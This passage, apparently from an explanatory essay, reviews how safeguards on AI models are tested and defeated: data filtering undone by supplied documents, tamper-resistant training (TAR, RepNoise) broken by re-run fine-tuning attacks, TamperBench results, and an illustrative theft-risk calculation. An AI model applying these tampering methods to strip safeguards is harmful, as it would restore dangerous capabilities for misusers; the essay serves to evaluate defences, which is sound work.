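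The more serious weakness is that an attacker can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer using a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking, an extra safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this at first. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

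*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists this problem as unsolved, but it gives a reason why filtering might help anyway. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also make poor use of a search engine on complicated tasks. Researchers could test this by comparing models with and without the relevant knowledge on such tasks.

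An owner who hosts a model can even benefit from its ability to use supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving vetted scientists access to a database of sensitive knowledge and withholding it from other users. A thief who took only the model would not get the database. But an owner who relies on output filters may see no reason to remove such knowledge from the model, especially if biologists pay to use it. If stolen, that model could be more dangerous than a published model of similar ability whose developer had filtered the training data.

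Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford made filtering more effective, at least in small models, by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of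 filtering worked better as the models grew. The models could also still learn to refuse medical questions, so an owner can use both filtering and refusal training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a step to filtering: at regular intervals throughout the main training, they trained models to do badly on some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make a model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, the attacker would need 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so it too seems to grow with model size. But the larger model had learned from about 20 billion tokens, and by this measure an attacker could undo its protection with only about 0.01% of that amount.

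Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this study, whereas the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 300 million. The models, filters and definitions of failure differed. A model may quickly learn to predict the wording of medical articles without learning enough to answer hard questions about biological weapons. A count of tokens or training steps is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the attacker had to achieve.

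### Training meant to resist tampering

Filtering requires the owner to train a model from scratch. A cheaper approach is to train a finished model further so that fine-tuning can't easily restore the dangerous behaviour. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand rigorous testing. The paper tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

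Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, within the threat models their inventors had chosen. Running some of the original attacks five times each, with only the random elements changed, was enough to defeat both defences. For TAR, they used a test of hazardous biology in which guessing scores 25%. TAR's inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack scored over 60%, close to the score of the original model without TAR.

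In the tests on biological weapons, 20 of the 28 attacks were the same attack with different settings, and the main result was an average over all 28 instead of the worst case. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data restored much of the knowledge that both methods had supposedly removed. That knowledge had probably stayed in the model without showing up in the tests.

Later tests covered more models and defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and searched for the best settings for each attack. They rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. They mostly studied models that refuse dangerous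 requests, so their results aren't evidence against data filtering.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models a key gap in the evidence.

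Training steps may be the wrong unit for measuring tamper resistance. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once attackers can use an AI model to do the engineering, tamper resistance can do little except raise their costs. If so, developers should report how much money and time an attack took. A figure of $100 is more useful to a buyer or regulator than 10,000 steps, because they can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend.

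### Including theft in the estimate

An owner can combine the hosted and stolen cases in one sum. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a hosted model, where an attempt means everything one attacker does to achieve one goal. The safeguards let through 2%, so 20 attempts succeed. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a thief has the parameters from the start of the year, and that all 1,000 attempts succeed if so. The expected number of successes is

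(1 − q) × s × N + q × r × N

where N is the number of attempts, q is the chance of theft, s is the share of attempts that succeed on the hosted model and r is the share that succeed after a theft. This gives 0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1 × 1,000 = 19 + 50 = 69. The hosted test pointed to 20 successes. It never covered the case that accounts for 50 of the 69.

All of these figures are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

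| Assumptions | Successes without a theft | Successes with a theft | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| Hosted safeguards let through 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| The chance of theft is 1% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Half of the attempts on the stolen copy fail | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| The thief shares the copy with nobody and makes 50 of the 1,000 attempts | 19 | 3 | 22 |

The middle two columns already account for how likely each case is. Making the filters four times as good reduces the total by only about a fifth, while making theft five times less likely more than halves it. If every attempt succeeds after a theft, theft accounts for more than half of the total whenever its probability is above about 2%, roughly the failure rate of the hosted safeguards. An owner with excellent filters should therefore probably spend the next dollar on guarding the parameters, or on safeguards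 that would still work after a theft.

The last row shows how much the result depends on what the thief does with the model. The original sum assumes that everyone who wants to misuse the model can get the stolen copy, which is realistic only if the thief posts it online or sells it widely. The table also counts all attempts equally, but 50 by a spy agency that kept the copy to itself could do more harm than 1,000 by amateurs.

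The average of 69 successes a year also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Under the original assumptions, the owner has a 95% chance of a year with about 20 successes and a 5% chance of a year with 1,000. If the public could cope with 20 successes but not with 1,000, the owner should give the theft case more weight than it gets in the average.

For a published model, q is 1, and all 1,000 attempts succeed unless some of the safeguards in the parameters hold. OpenAI in effect argued for releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that each success would do little extra harm. If a success with the published model helps an attacker only one-fiftieth as much as a success with a leading hosted model, then 1,000 successes with the published model do as much harm as 20 with the hosted one. Publication might also attract more attempts, which would raise N.

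### How to read a safety claim

Qi and colleagues recommend rating safeguards the way testers rate burglar-proof safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know that the rating doesn't cover explosives or a burglar who takes the safe away.

Claims about AI models are seldom this precise, so the reader has to find out where the model was running during the test and what the testers could change. Suppose a company announces that its model blocks 98% of attempts to get help with weapons. If the testers used the company's hosted service, the result doesn't show how much protection would remain after a theft. The account checks and filters would be gone, and the thief could remove the refusals. Unless the company also kept dangerous material out of the training data, there may be no protection left.

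The developer of an open-weight model might announce the same figure after testing the model as released. That figure is useful to a business that wants to run the model unchanged, but the reader can learn little from it about what somebody could do by fine-tuning the model. The reader should look for a second result, measured after people outside the company tried to retrain the model, and for how much they spent. If the developer says the model lacks dangerous knowledge, it also matters whether the testers could give it documents to read. If the developer says the model is no more dangerous than others, the reader should check the date and which models the developer compared it with.

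When developers don't say how they tested a model's safeguards, it is safest to assume that they tested them through their own service or on the model exactly as released, because those tests are the easiest to pass.
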